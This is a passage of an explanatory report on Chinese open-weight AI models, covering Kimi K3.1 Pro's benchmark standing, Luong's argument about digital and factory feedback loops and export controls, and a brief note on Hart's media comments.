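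On 23 October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more of the later, refining stage of training, and it published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer tasks, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranks it fourth on a broader index, with a score of 55. By December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the same index. EconoTimes gives its score as 46 or 47 rather than 55, so the exact gap is uncertain, but Moonshot was still behind.

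In a paper published four months before K3, Luong explains why China might benefit from open models even if they stay behind. She describes two feedback loops. The first is digital. A lab publishes a model's weights, and other developers adapt the model and publish their own versions. Labs learn from these versions and from one another's base models, so the next generation improves faster and attracts more users. By the end of 2025, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Some users are American. Fortune reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its own AI agent.

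The second loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer takes an open model and trains it further for a particular job, such as spotting defects. Cameras and sensors record how well it works, the company uses the data to improve the model, and the improved model can do harder jobs. In Luong's example, a factory in Guangdong used high-definition cameras to improve its inspections, which cut repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than a million yuan ($140,000) a year.

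Small models connect the two loops because the open ecosystem supplies them cheaply and factories can adapt and run them without the most advanced chips. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that small models cost 10 to 30 times less to run than the largest ones and can do most of the routine work in AI systems. She concludes that export controls can restrict the training of leading models but have little effect on the second loop, so Washington may be protecting the wrong advantage.

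The loop is weakest at the step where improvements made in factories are supposed to feed back into the shared models. A manufacturer that improves its inspections with its own data has good reason to keep both the data and the improved model to itself. If it does, Qwen doesn't benefit. Luong mentions robotics companies that have released their data, and government efforts to encourage sharing. She also quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, who complained in 2025 that the country's high-quality data were still "fragmented and scattered". The Guangdong savings are real but small, and they show that a company benefited from AI, not that the national loop is accelerating.

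K3 also fits the first loop much better than the second. It is so large that few factories could run it themselves, and building its successors will take a great deal of computing power. In late November, EconoTimes reported that the new American limits could delay models from both Moonshot and Z.ai, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 might slip from November into 2027. Such delays would be evidence that the controls still work against China's largest models, which is compatible with Luong's view that they miss the small ones.

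### Hart's comments to outside media

CSIS's ChinaPower listings and the recent work on Hart's staff page include no comments by him to news outlets, broadcasters or outside podcasts about AI, chips or technology policy. These sources are not a full record of his media appearances.
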